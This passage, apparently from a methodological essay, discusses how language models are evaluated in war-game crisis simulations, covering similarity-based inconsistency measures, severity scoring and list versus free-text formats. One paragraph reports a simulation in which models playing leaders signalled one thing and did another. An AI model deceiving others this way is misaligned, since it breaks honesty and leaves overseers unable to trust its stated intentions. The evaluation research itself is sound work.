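R is the average match for the tokens of x, P is the average match for the tokens of y, and F combines them. The evaluator subtracts the similarity from 1 to measure inconsistency, then averages the result over many pairs of responses.

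Shrivastava and colleagues checked that their measure was robust to rewording that kept the meaning. All five models gave responses inconsistent enough to indicate real differences in content, and some recommended plans had little or nothing in common. For most models, rewording the prompt without changing its meaning could produce more inconsistency than random sampling did.

A list could have hidden this. Two quite different plans might both lead a model to pick "increase military readiness", and the evaluator would record perfect consistency. But text similarity has no scale of severity, as two invented pairs of replies show:

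| Two replies | Difference in severity | Difference in wording |
|---|---|---|
| "Blockade the island's ports." / "Do not blockade the island's ports." | Large | Small |
| "Call the other side's defence minister." / "Propose talks in a neutral country." | Small | Large |

The measure is also symmetric, so it doesn't show which of two plans is more aggressive. A model that always recommends the same air strike would score as perfectly consistent. Two long plans may share nine of their ten steps and differ only in whether the tenth is a missile launch. Their similarity would probably be high, although that one step matters more than the other nine.

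Measuring escalation in free text requires judging how severe each plan is. A judge model could do this, but it would be subject to the parser errors described earlier, and conditional plans would be especially hard to score. "Fire only if they board our ship" is more aggressive than waiting but less aggressive than firing now. Scoring only the present action would leave out the threat, while scoring the worst action mentioned would count the threat as already carried out.

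A model's written statement may also differ from what it then does. In a 2026 nuclear crisis simulation by Payne, which Solopova and colleagues summarise, models playing opposing leaders sometimes signalled one thing and did another. An evaluator would have needed to record both the written signals and the actions to detect the deception.

### Deciding with and without a discussion

In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth, Corso and colleagues compared language models with more than a hundred national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. They also varied whether the model simulated a discussion between team members before giving the team's decision or gave the decision directly.

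The model's choices differed between these conditions. Because the crisis was the same in both, this difference is easier to interpret than one between two separate studies. It concerns the reasoning before the answer, since the model chose from predefined actions either way. Lamparth and colleagues found that the simulated discussions were poor in quality and that the players agreed far too readily. An evaluator who adds such a discussion to make the test more realistic may instead measure the effect of an unrealistic conversation.

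None of these crisis studies tests both a list and free text on the same scenario, so they can't show whether a list makes models more or less aggressive. Comparing results across the studies wouldn't help, because they used different scenarios and measures. Rivera and colleagues scored how severe older models' actions were in a scenario with invented countries, while Shrivastava and colleagues measured how similar models' plans were in a different crisis. High escalation in the first study and high inconsistency in the second neither contradict nor explain each other.

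A direct test would give the same model the same crisis with and without a list of actions, then have people rate the severity of each chosen or proposed action without knowing which format produced it. The listed actions would need to be rewritten as prose for the raters, or the wording would reveal the format. A third condition could offer the list with a space for the model to write its own action. If the model often used that space, the evaluator would learn which options the list had left out.
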